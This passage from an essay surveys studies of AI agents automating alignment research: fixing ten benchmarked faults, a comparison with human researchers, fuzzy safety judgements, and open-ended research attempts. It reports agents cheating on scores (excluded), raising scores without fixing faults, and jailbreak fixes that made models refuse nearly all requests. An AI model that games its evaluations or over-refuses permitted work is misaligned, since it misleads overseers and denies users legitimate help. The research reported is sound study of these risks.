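C has the highest ordinary average and A the lowest. The geometric mean reverses the order because it multiplies the scores together, and one score near zero makes the product near zero. An agent that made a model resist two kinds of jailbreak but neglected a third would therefore get little or no credit. The program also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

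Scores rose on all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault, the selected methods reduced it in almost every case. The team excluded the 2.4% of methods that involved cheating.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what companies hope to do, which is to have one model help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's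 score on that same audit, which covered only those faults.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, the team recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the team implemented and scored their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

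Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents had dozens of chances to do so. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea could get a zero because it failed on a single benchmark or made the model worse at following instructions. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

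The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and chance shifted each score by a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. With four equally good human ideas, roughly the number per fault, the highest would be only about three points too high. The agents' methods did work on benchmarks that the agents never saw, but the comparison with humans used the benchmarks on which the agents had been competing.

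The 28 researchers may not have been the strongest in the field either. People at frontier developers may have more time, resources and incentive to develop a good idea. The experiment is therefore better evidence about competent researchers making one attempt than about the exceptional people Yudkowsky thinks alignment needs.

A company may care more about cost than about who would win a fair contest. The team paid its researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the chips for training cost extra. Even if a researcher with time to revise could beat the agents, a company might reasonably use agents for this kind of problem and have the researcher work on a different one.

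The team also tested whether human ideas would help the agents, and found similar results in 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help on jailbreaks, because within about 20 attempts the agents had drifted towards the same approaches.

This seems to conflict with the benefit that Wen and colleagues found from assigning directions. The two experiments used different problems and models, but the kind of guidance may also explain the difference. Wen's agents received vague directions and worked out the details themselves, whereas Chen's received complete proposals. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues found that detailed ideas written in advance by Claude worked much worse than vague directions.

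All the agents read a survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that this research was unnecessary either. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods and not simply to contradict people. The agent's method closed 82% of the gap, mostly by developing an idea that other researchers had already published.

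### What the benchmarks had to get right

The agents' success depended on how well people had chosen the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some methods got high scores by making the model refuse almost everything, and in the worst case the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this and added a separate check, which rejected those methods.

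The check on general ability was weaker. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A company's customers might notice such a loss, so someone would have to decide whether the gain in safety was worth it.

All ten faults already had public benchmarks, and the team inspected examples from each benchmark by hand before using it. The version on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the qualification "well-characterized". That qualification matters because agents cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a limit of their method and suggest training a model to predict which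 failures the next generation of AI will have.

### Work that people cannot reliably judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why success on such faults may not carry over to the rest of alignment research. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, though people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

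At least two tasks in alignment research may be of this kind. One is judging how much an experiment on a substitute reveals about a dangerous system. The other is combining many results into an estimate of whether a system is safe, which is hard because the results may depend on the same assumption.

Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is as likely as not to be secretly pursuing its own goal. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the estimated risk falls to about 0.1%. If they all rely so heavily on one assumption that they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. A developer who mistook the second case for the first could be disastrously overconfident even if every paper were accurate.

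Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same errors, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to check.

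In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. A developer that wrongly judges a very powerful system to be safe might not get the chance to correct its mistake. Yudkowsky's concern about feedback applies here even to honest and capable agents.

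Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they could confirm this only if they were able to judge the harder tasks. They could also divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but some of those parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods for recombining the parts do not handle shared assumptions well.

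The paper makes an argument but does not measure how often reviewers miss agents' errors. Agents might also find mistakes in one another's work that people would have missed. Still, Chen and colleagues accept the distinction, and they chose their ten faults partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than people's opinions, to tell whether a method worked.

### Open-ended research questions

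Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a ready-made score. They found two research teams that had each submitted a paper to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made it public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. An agent received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to rented chips. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

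The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents, but the agents solved every other engineering problem themselves. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected them to hit errors they could not resolve.

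The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to their own, but had tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

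AI reviewers had already told the agents about many of these weaknesses. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, yet they added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. In this case, the criticism was good enough to show that something was wrong, and the agents failed to act on it. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

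Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it ran weak experiments and produced nothing new. It spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have influenced the design. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. The original researchers had worked for months, and nobody gave a competent newcomer the same question and six days, so the study doesn't show that such a person would have done better than the agents.

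The contrast with Chen's experiment is still informative because both studies used the same model. Chen's agents did not have to decide what counted as progress, since they got feedback from a program after every attempt. The agents in the other study had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. Later models may do this better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer ones.

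### Which abilities become scarcer

Employers interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025, before either study appeared, expected a similar division. They predicted that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and skill at directing AI systems to matter more. In their experience, senior engineers noticed when a coding agent's code was badly designed and told it what to change, while junior engineers often accepted the code and built on it until someone had to rewrite it.

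Wen and colleagues suggest that if good taste only means choosing directions that turn out to work, a team might do as well by trying many different directions. That is plausible when tests are quick and trustworthy. One chip can complete about 48 half-hour training runs in a day. But if each test takes a week, the same chip can complete only 52 in a year, and a researcher who can rule out half of the bad ideas beforehand saves months. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days, so even well-defined safety problems may become slow to test.

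Taken together, the experiments and interviews suggest that some abilities will become easier to obtain, while demand for others will grow faster than the number of people who have them:

| Ability | Likely change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code for experiments | Less scarce | Agents did nearly all of it, even on open-ended questions |
| Finding and combining published methods | Less scarce | Agents surveyed the literature and built successful methods from it |
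| Improving a method against a trusted score | Less scarce | Agents beat researchers' single attempts on seven faults at low cost |
| Designing tests that capture the real fault | More scarce | Agents can raise a score without fixing the fault |
| Seeing that an approach has failed and finding a better one | More scarce | Agents kept to weak approaches despite repeated criticism |
| Judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe | More scarce | Agents can produce more evidence than people can check, and its errors may be related |

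The evidence is strongest for the first three rows. The last row relies on the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which nobody has yet tested on a real decision to release a model.

The first three rows mostly list the abilities of MATS's Iterators. If agents take over much of the Iterators' work, a safety team may need fewer people but will depend more on the judgement of those who remain. This makes Shah's view, that ordinary researchers can do useful work under a good mentor, less relevant to hiring, because the mentor can now give much of that work to agents. It does not make Yudkowsky's view correct, since designing a good test for sycophancy takes experience and care but probably not a one-in-a-million mind.

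Automation could also leave fewer researchers with good judgement in the future. Many senior researchers developed theirs by running experiments and finding out which of their expectations were wrong. A company that gives all such work to agents saves its mentors' time now, but it may train fewer people who can later tell when the agents are mistaken. Newcomers could still learn by checking agents' results and predicting which experiments will fail, though employers would have to pay them for work that leads to few papers of their own.

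Agents may spare the few people with original ideas much of the technical work needed to develop them. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, suggested that AI labour might compress decades of technical work into a much shorter time, so he thought it worth starting research that would otherwise finish too late to matter. A theorist might then need only to state a promising problem clearly enough for agents to work on it, and to recognise whether their answer was right.
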